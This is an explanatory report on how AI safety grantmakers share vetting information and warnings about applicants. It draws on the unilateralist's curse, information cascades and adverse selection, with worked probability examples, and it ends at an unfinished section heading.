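# How AI safety funders consult each other and share information about applicants

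## The funders and the decisions they make separately

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research, policy work, and the courses and fellowships that bring people into the field. Much of the work outside AI companies and governments depends on philanthropic grants. In this report, a funder is a person or organisation that decides where grant money goes, whether the money is their own or a donor's.

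Each funder decides for itself which grants to make, and an applicant whom one funder rejects can apply to another. So funders sometimes ask each other about an applicant, share what they learned when they checked one, or warn each other that a project could do damage.

### Who gives, and how much

Manifund, a platform where donors fund publicly posted project proposals, keeps a running list of AI safety grantmakers. The November 1 edition of its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen in its main table.

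| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker and donor adviser, mainly for Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1B | No, but runs open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M | No |
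| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools donors' money for work in Europe and Asia | no figure | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform where several funders split the cost of grants, launched in July 2026 | $0 | $45M | Yes |
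| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | No |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that began granting at scale in 2026 | $0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund of the investor Jan Beckers, launched in September 2026 | no figure | about $10M | Yes |
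| Manifund | Funding platform with regrantors | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Small grants to people and projects starting out | $1.2M | $4M | Yes |

Coefficient's $409M is 72% of the 2025 column's total of about $566M. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and it gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Facebook co-founder Moskovitz started in 2011.

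The 72% is a rough number, but none of the uncertainties here moves Coefficient's share far from 70%. Manifund warns that many of its amounts are best guesses from public information and that some money appears in two rows, as when AISTOF makes grants through Manifund. It doesn't expect the overlap to change the overall pattern. For Coefficient, it added up the public grant lists of two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly, and those lists are incomplete. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower count of $351M in 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Using that figure, its share would be 69%. Longview's total is also uncertain. Longview Philanthropy reported over $50M for 2025 in one post, and Manifund found later statements from the same organisation of over $60M and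 over $75M, the last of them covering all its causes. The SFF total is firmer, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives $34.33M recommended and $34.92M expected to go out, part of it conditional on matching donations.

On the 2026 estimates, Coefficient's share drops to about 54% of $1.85B, even though its own giving more than doubles. Most of the drop depends on two questionable numbers. Longview's $200M was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250M is Manifund's own estimate, and by November 1 the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it described in June as nearly final. If Longview gave only as much as it did in 2025 and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing, Coefficient's share would be back at 68%.

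Funders listed in separate rows sometimes also share a donor. Moskovitz's money pays for most of Coefficient's grants and for $29.03M of the $63.13M that SFF's 2026 Main Round recommended. Lightcone Commons expected about $5M more from him for its first round. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, pays for the rest of the SFF round and offered Lightcone Commons $10M if others gave the same amount. Whether a project gets funded depends on who decides, and different people decide at each funder.

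The people who decide on grants outnumber the funders. Regrantors receive a budget from a donor or platform and give it away on their own judgement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 22 regrantors and 331 grants, worth $5.1M in total. SFF similarly gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants between its rounds.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

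The LTFF, in the bottom row of the table, was small, but for years it was where people with an idea and no connections could apply. EA Funds, the group of funds that included the LTFF, counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, totaling just under $35M. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but only 20 in 2025, before it ended.

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed it in August 2026. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by one of the managers, gives the reasons. The managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Many of the grants the writer was most excited about, which were to individuals, for-profit companies or projects close to policy, were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Other grantmakers had also begun to fund the kind of work that the LTFF had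 once funded almost alone.

About $3.7M remained. The managers set aside roughly $2.8M for existing applicants and projects within the fund's old scope, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round, and gave about $0.9M to start the Transformative AI Fund. The replacement has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and a narrower scope. It funds early-stage projects on powerful AI, typically with less than $150,000.

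EA Funds could have kept the LTFF's name, but the departing managers thought that would mislead donors, because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If so, those people also held much of the fund's knowledge about applicants, and they are still involved in grantmaking. Oliver Habryka, one of them, runs Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, advises the new fund and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons, as does Lundin.

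### One application, from form to payment

Suppose a researcher asked the LTFF for a small grant in early summer 2026 and was still waiting in August. Another funder's knowledge could reach the LTFF at several points.

The first is the application form, which let applicants allow the LTFF to show their application to other funders. If our researcher agreed, the managers sent the application to Lightcone Commons, which then emailed the researcher about it. The managers might also pass it to Lundin, and they reserved the right to do so even if they had turned it down. If the researcher refused, the application stayed with the LTFF, and any later funder would start with no information.

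At Lightcone Commons, a screening team reads every application when it arrives. Part-time evaluators then assess the applications, and their rankings guide where other people's money goes. Starting in the second round, evaluators will also be able to read comments that colleagues left about the same applicant in earlier rounds, if those colleagues made them widely visible.

During evaluation, an assessor can ask other people about an applicant, but how much they learn depends on the applicant. In a public question session that the Long-Term Future Fund held in December 2020, Habryka said the fund's process worked well for small projects, and for established organisations that already had other evaluators it could talk to. For a first-time applicant, there may be only one earlier funder who said no, or nobody at all, so assessors can learn least from consultation about the newcomers whom the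 small funders exist to serve.

Funders on Lightcone Commons see nearly all the evaluations before they decide how much to give, and none of them can block another's grant. Other funders involve very few people in each decision. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and a recent $10M grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in five days on average. Quick decisions help applicants who have rent to pay, but they also leave less time for other people's views to reach the funder, unless the investigator asks for them.

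The last stage consists of final legal and financial checks, then payment. Lightcone Commons planned to pay within a month of announcing its recommendations. New information can still change the outcome at this stage, but only for money that hasn't been paid. On October 3, 2026, three days after publishing its recommendations, SFF withdrew one because it found some of the recipient's public statements objectionable. It had already paid that person a quick grant.

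### Sharing, consulting and warning

Funders mainly save time by sharing vetting results, such as references, budget checks and assessments of earlier projects. Applicants also benefit because they answer the same questions less often, and a shared report can help them as easily as it can hurt them.

A funder about to make a grant may know or suspect that another funder declined it, and can ask why. The reason may be a serious worry about the applicant, or only a poor fit with the other funder. In the second case, the refusal is close to a reason for someone else to fund the work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that Good Ventures passes over some opportunities that Coefficient considers outstanding, and gives certain conservative policy groups as an example of a poor fit.

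Funders volunteer warnings when they think a project has serious downside risk, meaning a chance that it leaves the world worse off rather than just wasting the money. For example, a clumsy lobbying campaign could turn legislators against a whole subject. The warning is usually a flag, which tells other funders about the concern but leaves them free to fund the project anyway. A veto is stronger because it lets one party stop a grant that others want to make. Funders with separate budgets have no veto over each other unless they agree to create one.

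In practice, funders mix the three in conversation, and outsiders can't always tell which is happening. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has said that his organisation and the OpenAI Foundation compare notes (The Next Web, 2026), which could mean discussing individual applicants or strategy.

### More funders, more chances of a yes

If five funders judge a project independently, and each has a one in ten chance of approving it, the chance that at least one approves is 41%. This holds for both an excellent project that most people underrate and a harmful one that most people recognize as such.

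The main benefit of having many funders is that an excellent project overlooked by one can be funded by another. Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders partly because they can correct its blind spots. It admits that it was slow to see how much more valuable technical safety work had become as AI systems improved, and it was glad that AISTOF had been funding some in the meantime. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a more striking case. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160M. The source is a fundraising post that picks out successes, so it shows that an early independent grant can succeed, but not how often.

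Only six of the thirteen funders in the table take general applications, and together they expect to give about $142M in 2026, under 8% of the total. Coefficient's open calls make somewhat more money open to applicants. Most of the rest goes to projects that funders find through their own research, or to applicants in calls that open for only a few months. Applicants who are refused and try elsewhere are therefore mainly seeking smaller grants. But new organisations start with smaller grants, often a few tens of thousands of dollars, and the number of people able to make grants of that size is growing quickly.

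Each additional funder is one more who might misjudge a harmful project and fund it. Nick Bostrom and others have called the general problem the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can each act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will do something harmful by mistake.

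## Why one mistaken funder is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is the standard account of the unilateralist's curse, though it was written with scientists, journalists and governments in mind rather than grantmakers. One of its cases is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859, partly for the hunting. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but the rabbits Austin brought were enough to multiply and destroy large areas of farmland. A funder with its own budget can likewise make a harmful grant even if every other funder has declined to.

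The problem is similar to the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders guess what an item is worth and the highest guess wins, so the winner tends to overpay even when the guesses are right on average. When any one funder can start a project, the most optimistic funder's judgement similarly decides whether it goes ahead. As more funders assess the project, their highest estimate tends to rise further above its true value, even though their average estimate becomes more accurate.

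This can happen even if nobody is greedy or careless. Bostrom and his co-authors assume that everyone wants the common good, that each person can act alone, and that the project has the same effect whoever starts it. In their model, each person's estimate of the project's value has an independent random error, which is as likely to make it too high as too low. Everyone acts on their own estimate without allowing for what the others might think.

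### Five funders and a harmful project

In this hypothetical example, a project has a true value of −1, so the world would be better without it. Five funders each estimate that value with an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical error is about as large as the harm. A funder makes the grant if its estimate is above zero.

If a project has negative value V, and F(x) is the chance that a funder's error in estimating that value is below x, each funder wrongly approves the project with probability p = 1 − F(−V). At least one of N funders approves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With V = −1, p is 15.9%, so each funder correctly rejects the project about 84% of the time. The chance that at least one funds it is still 57.8% with five funders and 82% with ten.

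Other ways of deciding give very different results. The table also includes a good project, worth +1, which the same funders judge with the same errors.

| How the five funders decide | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can say yes | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| At least two must say yes | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| All copy the first funder's verdict | 15.9% | 15.9% |
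| A majority must say yes | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| They average their estimates and fund if the result is above zero | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Averaging does best because independent errors partly cancel. The average of five estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.45 instead of 1, so it would have to be off by more than two standard deviations for a project worth −1 to be approved. Requiring one more yes removes over two thirds of the risk of funding a harmful project and loses almost no good ones.

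The top and bottom rows mirror each other. Bostrom and colleagues treat one party's power to spoil a project as the same problem in reverse, and they cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. A veto therefore leaves the curse in place, because it moves the decision from the most optimistic funder to the most pessimistic one.

A veto could still be worth having if harmful projects do much more damage than good ones do good. With equal numbers of both and the error rates in the table, a veto beats a majority vote only if a harmful project does more than about 18 times as much damage as a good project does good. Letting any one funder approve a project beats a majority vote only if a good project does more than about 18 times as much good as a harmful one does damage. People who agree on these numbers can therefore want opposite rules,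 depending on whether they worry about catastrophes or hope for rare, enormous successes.

One compromise is to decide by majority vote but give each member a veto. *The Superiority of Majority Rules with Veto Power* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) shows that this does better than the unanimity rules that committees commonly use. Members can vote no when they have mild doubts and save the veto for serious ones, whereas under unanimity any no vote blocks the proposal.

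### Three remedies

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could start or spoil something alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this, and funders already use versions of all three.

The most obvious remedy is collective deliberation, in which people share data and reasoning before they decide. Funders do this when they pass on vetting results, read each other's evaluations on Lightcone Commons, or ask a colleague elsewhere why an application failed. But deliberation takes time, and the parties may not know about each other. For example, a regrantor with a $50,000 budget may be unaware that four other people have looked at the same proposal. Sometimes the information is dangerous to spread, as with a method for making a pathogen more infectious. People can also still disagree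 after seeing all the same facts.

The second remedy, which the paper calls meta-rationality, doesn't require funders to talk to each other. If somebody else is going to pay anyway, a funder's decision changes little, so it should consider the case in which every other funder has said no. In that case its own favourable estimate is probably too high, and it should set a bar above zero for that estimate. For projects whose values average zero and vary about as much as the funders' errors do, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best bar is 0.54 for two decision-makers and 1 for four. With four funders, raising the bar from zero to 1 cuts the chance that the −1 project goes ahead from about 50% to 9%, while the chance of losing the +1 project rises from almost nothing to 6%.

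Funders do something similar when they set a higher bar for a project that others have probably already seen. But the right bar depends on how many other funders there are and whether they are raising their bars too. According to the paper, people are unlikely to manage the full calculation.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, explores how far this remedy could go. If every funder reasoned "if nobody else is acting, I must have missed something", they would all hold back. Their inaction would then be no evidence about the project, and each would have reason to trust its own judgement again. They can escape this loop if each acts on a favourable impression only some of the time. With 15 people who are each right 75% of the time, and with good and bad projects equally likely and equally important, that share is about 15%. The post's formulas imply that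 a harmful project then goes ahead in 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone simply follows their own impression. If they talked to each other and took a majority vote, the figure would fall to 2%. The post presents this as a correction to how people use the paper, not a rebuttal, since the published result is explicitly about people who act on their own judgement alone.

The remaining remedy is moral deference, where people keep their opinions but let someone else, or the group, decide. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, cuts the five funders' error rate to that of a single judge, 15.9%. More sensible rules are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if you think a majority would agree. A funder practises moral deference by declining a grant after a colleague's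 warning, even though the warning didn't convince them, or by joining a pooled fund and accepting its veto. A flag counts as deliberation instead, because it doesn't bind anyone.

If only people able to fund a project take part in such a vote, the group may be skewed, because those who thought that kind of project harmful may never have set out to fund it. The people the project would affect would also have no say. Bostrom and his co-authors leave open who should vote, noting mainly that the people able to act are often the easiest to identify.

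### Why evidence is worth more than verdicts

In the table, funders who average their estimates are wrong 1.3% of the time, and funders who copy the first verdict are wrong 15.9%. Both groups communicate, but averaging combines evidence from five people, while copying uses only the first person's evidence, no matter how many funders copy it.

Copying can be reasonable for each person who does it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how people can come to copy earlier decisions whatever their own information, which is called an information cascade. In its model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private clue that is right more often than not, and can see what earlier people decided but not what clues they had. The first person follows their clue. The second person also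 follows their clue if it agrees with the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two have both said no, the third should say no even with a favourable clue, because the two refusals outweigh it. The third person's refusal then reveals nothing about their clue, so the fourth person is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that.

The three economists give the example of an academic paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who knows that another journal rejected it will lean towards rejection, and a referee who knows about two rejections will lean further. The same can happen to a grant application. The fifth refusal may look like strong evidence even when it adds no information to the first two.

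A cascade can start quickly. If each funder is right 84.1% of the time, as in the five-funder example, and good and bad projects are equally common, there is an 87% chance that the third funder's own evidence no longer affects its decision. The group copies the wrong answer in 10.6% of cases, and adding more funders to the queue doesn't lower that rate. This is better than if every funder copied the first verdict, because the second funder sometimes disagrees with the first, but it is still eight times the error rate of funders who average their estimates.

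In the model, if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else copies them. Those later people would do better if the first person were slightly less reliable than they are, rather than slightly more, because the second person would then still use their own evidence. Similarly, a large funder with more staff could lead other funders to worse decisions by announcing its view early, even though that view is usually sound. As a precaution, each funder could write down its own assessment before asking for anyone else's.

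Cascades are also easy to break, because so little evidence supports them. A single new public fact can break one, even if it is less informative than any individual's private clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often a group settles on the correct answer over 1,000 decisions when each person is right 75% of the time. The group does so 81% of the time with no new public information, 86% with an average of one piece of public evidence per 1,000 decisions, and 98% with an average of ten.

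A funder that rejects an applicant helps other funders more by sharing its specific reason, such as "two of the three referees said the lead hadn't finished the last project," than by saying only "we turned them down." The next funder can check whether the reason is accurate and still true, and decide how much it matters for a different kind of grant. It can also notice when another funder's objection relies on the same two referees.

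### Where grantmaking departs from the model

Funders often make the same mistakes, because they read the same research, know the same people and may call the same referee. Suppose half of the variance in each funder's error comes from a source common to all five. The chance that at least one of them funds the −1 project falls from 57.8% to 41%, since they are less likely to disagree. But the error rate from averaging their estimates rises from 1.3% to nearly 10%, because averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If the funders' errors were identical, every rule in the table would give 15.9%. Shared errors therefore make the curse somewhat milder and consultation much less useful. A funder with unusual sources contributes more to a discussion than one who has read the same things as the others.

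The model also doesn't account for differences in values. One funder may think a campaign to halt AI development is badly needed, and another may think it's harmful. If the first funds it, the second will see the grant as a unilateral mistake, but no amount of evidence about the applicant would settle the disagreement. Good Ventures' reluctance to fund certain conservative policy groups is a milder case. Another funder would be wrong to count it as one more estimate that the groups' work does more harm than good.

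The model also assumes that one yes is enough, which is true only of small grants. A project that needs $1M can't do much with $50,000 from one funder. If it needs two independent supporters, the risk falls from 58% to 18%, as the table's second row shows. That protection disappears if the second funder pays because the first one did. The curse is therefore strongest for starter grants, which one regrantor can cover alone. These small grants can still do a lot of harm, since a clumsy lobbying campaign costs very little.

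Some projects will happen whether or not anyone funds them, perhaps because the applicant has savings or investors, or is willing to work unpaid. Refusing such a project prevents only the part that the grant would have added, because the applicant decides whether to go ahead. The applicant has already passed through the same kind of selection, as one of the people who considered doing something similar and thought it a good idea. In these cases, a conversation that changes the applicant's plan may prevent more harm than a refusal.

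The number of relevant funders, N, also varies by project, because it includes only those who would see the project and could pay for it. N might be two for an obscure proposal, but it could be dozens for a well-known one that has been looking for money for a year.

### The case against deferring

Many people in history have acted alone and been right. Bostrom and his co-authors raise this point themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of American policy in Vietnam. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that the relevant voters might include the public, who could well have favoured publication. They also allow that the unilateralist's curse may have done good on balance, by offsetting an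 even stronger tendency to obey.

Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, thinks that the tendency to conform is still strong. People defer out of loyalty and habit, and those who don't may lose praise, promotion or funding. A general rule in favour of conformity would add to these pressures. Hornbein thinks anyone who wants to stop a project should argue from the specific harm it would do, and that in fields where caution is necessary, such as weapons technology, people already know the dangers. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may conform by instinct about as much as the curse requires, in which case adding deliberate conformity would be too much.

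One commenter under Hornbein's post thinks that Galileo and Ellsberg are poor tests, because they and their opponents didn't want the same things. On this view, the curse applies better to groups such as effective altruists, who came together because they share an idea of the common good. Many AI safety funders belong to that movement or grew out of it. Others argue that newer technologies can do irreversible damage worldwide, so past success with lone inventors is a poor guide. Someone answers that people in every age could have said this about their own time. Another comment proposes to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which means forming independent views, because agreement between them is strong evidence, and then consulting the whole range of views before doing anything important.

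Hornbein's demand for specific harms fits the lesson about cascades, since a specific harm is evidence, unlike a general appeal to caution. His historical argument applies better to applicants than to funders. The mavericks he admires, such as Galileo, mostly needed protection from people with power over them. Applicants are in a similar position, and having many independent funders protects them. A funder who ignores five well-founded warnings is much less like those mavericks.

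Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. Existing institutions often limit the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the dangers. Early grants can work the same way when a project could do harm only after it has grown, since the applicants will have to convince other funders before then. Later funders can't provide this check if the project would do harm in its first month.

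Armstrong's exceptions are tail risks (unlikely events that do extreme harm), poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he thought that future AI would be all three at once. His point about tail risks is that, with little past data, people rely on their own theories and reach very different conclusions. In the five-funder example, the worst projects are the easiest to catch only when the errors stay the same size, so that a project worth −2 gets past at least one of the five just 11% of the time. If the errors double along with the harm, the figure is back at 57.8%.

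The 2013 working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) raises a further objection that the published version leaves out. The principle helps groups coordinate, including groups that already have a lot of power and use it badly. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which does less damage if each boss is inclined to leave. The objection also applies to well-meaning funders who share a mistaken view of which work is useful, because closer coordination makes it harder for anything outside that view to get money.

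## What another funder's refusal tells you

By the time a funder hears about a project, other funders may already have looked at it. They will have funded many of the best projects they saw, so the ones still looking for money tend to be worse than average. Grantmakers call this adverse selection.

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) warns new funders that if a fairly well-known project has no funding, there is a decent chance that the LTFF or a similar funder has already assessed it and turned it down, sometimes for private reasons. (Longtermist grantmaking is giving aimed at the long-run future, including AI safety.) Linch assessed applications for the LTFF as a volunteer and occasional contractor. New grantmakers were appearing at the time, and some rich donors wanted to pick grants themselves instead of deferring to funds, which Linch welcomed.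 The warning applies less to a project that a funder hears about through private contacts, because its founders may never have applied anywhere.

A newcomer who finds such a project usually can't tell whether no other funder has looked at it, or whether one refused it for a good reason, a bad reason, or a reason that doesn't matter to the newcomer, such as a rule against funding companies. If the reason was bad, the newcomer has found a bargain. Linch wasn't sure how to handle this. Funding everything that looks good runs into the unilateralist's curse and wastes money, but existing grantmakers make mistakes too, and those who coordinate closely may make the same ones.

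### Five refusals at the LTFF

Linch's post includes nine anonymised cases, with some details switched and some cases merged. In the first five, the problem was the work itself.

An academic wanted money for research meant to reduce the risk of human extinction, in a field nobody at the LTFF knew. Linch asked around and found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said the supposedly new line of research was already common there. The second application had plenty of buzzwords and a few endorsements, but Linch and colleagues couldn't see how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer.

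The third applicant proposed to re-examine AI safety from an academic perspective rare in the field. An acquaintance of Linch's who worked in roughly that area didn't know the exact subfield, but thought the applicant's published work lacked rigour. The last two applicants had received LTFF research grants before. One had produced no results, not even negative ones, and hadn't explained why. The other had produced results, but the LTFF thought they were too mediocre to justify spending more of its scarce money. Linch guessed that mediocre results were the most common reason for refusal on the list.

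Some of these refusals should matter more to the next funder than others. Any funder would want to know about the missing results, and the LTFF was in the best position to know about them. The false claim of originality matters to anyone who might rely on the same application, and Linch counts it as a problem of character rather than competence. The judgement about rigour is weaker evidence because it came from one person outside the subfield, and a funder with better contacts could get a better one. Whether mediocre results justify a refusal depends on the funder's bar, so a funder with more money or fewer good applications could reasonably fund the same person.

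Only the disguised capabilities research raises an obvious worry about harm, even though Linch chose the cases partly for their relevance to downside risk. According to Linch, the LTFF and other funders refuse projects mainly because they don't expect the results to justify the cost. A funder who hears only that another funder refused a project should therefore suspect poor value for money before danger.

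### What one refusal is worth

How much a refusal should lower another funder's opinion of a proposal depends on how much more often the first funder refuses bad proposals than good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 out of 100 proposals are worth funding, and that the first funder refuses 40% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. It refuses 12 good proposals and 63 bad ones, so 16% of the 75 it refuses are good. The refusal should therefore lower the second funder's estimate of the chance that a proposal is worth funding from 30% to 16%.

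By Bayes' theorem, a refusal multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by the chance of refusing a good one divided by the chance of refusing a bad one. Here the odds start at 3 to 7. This funder approves 60% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, so each independent refusal multiplies the odds by 4/9, and an approval multiplies them by 6.

| What the new funder knows | Chance that the proposal is good |
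|---|---|
| Nothing about other funders' views | 30% |
| One funder refused it on its merits | 16% |
| Two funders refused it independently | 8% |
| One funder refused it and a second copied the refusal | 16% |
| A funder refused it under a policy unrelated to quality | 30% |
| A funder refused it, and that funder's policies rule out half of all proposals, good and bad alike | 24% |
| A very selective funder refused it (one that refuses 80% of good proposals and 98% of bad ones) | 26% |
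| One funder refused it and another independently approved it | 53% |

The 24% is an average of two quite different situations. If the new funder asks and learns that a policy was responsible, its estimate goes back to 30%, and if it learns that the refusal was about quality, the estimate drops to 16%. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, recommends this kind of check as an often good solution to adverse selection, although the other funder may have to keep part of its reasoning secret. ("LARPing" means play-acting, and the post warns that many of its points don't come from experience.)

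A refusal from the selective funder is weak evidence against a proposal, because that funder turns down nearly everything, including most of the good proposals. An approval from it is much stronger evidence and would raise the estimate to 81%.

Adverse selection also makes a later funder look worse than it is. If a second funder has the same judgement as the first but sees only the 75 proposals the first refused, it will fund about seven good ones and six bad ones. Just over half of its grants will be good, compared with 72% of the first funder's. But those seven good projects would get nothing if the second funder treated every refusal as final.

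In a comment under Linch's post, Niki Kotsenko asked what share of refusals came from each of several causes. If the applicant is the problem, every funder should refuse. If the proposal was weak, the applicant has probably improved it since. Kotsenko thought a refusal for poor fit might even count in a project's favour. If the funder ran out of money, the refusal means nothing. Nobody in the thread answered Kotsenko's question.

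Whether to fund a project with an estimated 16% chance of being good depends on the stakes. With the numbers above, a grant is worth making at 30% if the benefit of a good project is at least 2.3 times the loss from a bad one. After one refusal on the merits the ratio has to be above 5, and after two it has to be nearly 12. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, thinks the best projects easily exceed ratios like these. He compares grantmaking to investing in very young companies, where one huge success pays for 99 failures. His own example is Manifold, a prediction-market company he worked on before Manifund. The startup investor YC and another programme turned it down before the blogger Scott Alexander's ACX Grants funded it.

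Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a grant can do damage, for example by paying for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing. Chen agreed, and used two hypothetical sets of 100 projects to show when this matters. In one, a single project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest do nothing, so funding all of them does 600 units of good. In the other, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding all of them does 1,000 units of harm. Intuitively, he thinks the world is closer to the first. That fits Linch's point that most refusals concern value for money, but it is no reason to ignore a refusal that was about harm.

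### How much to defer

In the same thread, Michael Dickens suggested that a funder should defer to others more in a field where most of them investigate independently, and do more of its own checking in a field where they mostly follow each other. He thought effective altruist grantmaking might be the first kind of field. Venture capital seemed to him to be the second kind, since most investors don't want to back a startup until somebody else has. In the table, two independent refusals lower the estimate to 8%, but it stays at 16% if one funder copied the other's refusal.

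If every funder investigates applicants, each can save effort by deferring to the others' refusals. As more funders defer, each refusal contains less information, and checking tends to become worthwhile again. Dickens supposed that there must be some balance at which everyone defers to the same extent. Other commenters connected this with the economists Grossman and Stiglitz, who argued in 1980 that market prices can't reflect all available information, because then nobody would earn anything by gathering it.

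AI safety funders seem to fall somewhere between judging projects independently and relying on each other's decisions. The LTFF did independent work when it searched for a scientist in an unfamiliar field. But Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of the funding platform AI Safety Impact Markets, had heard of funders who reasoned that if a project was the kind the LTFF funds and the LTFF hadn't funded it, something was probably wrong with it. They were assuming the LTFF had rejected the project because of its quality, when the applicant may never have approached the LTFF.

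Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has taken part in four SFF rounds, makes a similar complaint about large regranting organisations. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he calls them bureaucratic, conservative, worried about negative selection and prone to correlated mistakes. He gives no examples, and he is promoting a rival platform that pays its evaluators a share of the money they direct. Still, the last two faults go together, because funders who worry about other funders' refusals will tend to refuse the same applicants.

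A funder can also deliberately look for projects that other funders might not support. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, by a Manifund regrantor, describes grants to such projects, including two that Open Philanthropy had, in a complicated sense, passed on. The regrantor held back from other exciting projects because someone else could evaluate them with less effort.

### Good Ventures narrows its giving

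For most applicants, a refusal from Open Philanthropy mattered more than any other, because Open Philanthropy advised the field's largest donors. Stanford PACS, a Stanford University centre that studies philanthropy, points out that Good Ventures has no staff. Open Philanthropy's staff investigated projects and recommended grants, and Good Ventures paid for them. As long as Good Ventures accepted nearly every recommendation, outsiders could treat a refusal as the staff's opinion of the project.

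In *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Alexander Berger announced that the foundation would leave a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and would by default stop expanding into new causes. He gave the example of research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures wouldn't fund. Staff would also face a higher bar for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited time and attention. Berger wrote that he expected the opportunities left for other funders to look stronger as a result.

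Moskovitz explained his reasons in the comments. Besides money, grants took energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence, and he had less of these to spare. He felt responsible for what his grantees did but couldn't know them all, and he had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. He first tried to deal with individual cases, but he couldn't tell at the time of a grant whether it would cause trouble. He then excluded whole areas, accepting that this would "leave potential value on the table".

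A refusal on these grounds is close to the policy row in the table, since it applies to everyone in an area, however good their work. Moskovitz said he had chosen areas where he had little conviction as well as a high risk of trouble, so the refusal is some evidence about his view of the area, but not about a particular applicant.

The affected areas were a small part of Good Ventures' giving, but the change made many more refusals ambiguous. The announcement didn't list the areas, so commenters had to piece them together. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure lost its access to the money, thought the exclusions covered particular methods, associations and conclusions as well as topics. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he said that from about mid-2023 or early 2024 a project had to be *obviously* low in reputational risk, because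 Open Philanthropy's staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If so, staff were also turning down projects that Good Ventures might have accepted. The podcast's hosts call the episode one-sided.

### The argument over Open Philanthropy's silence

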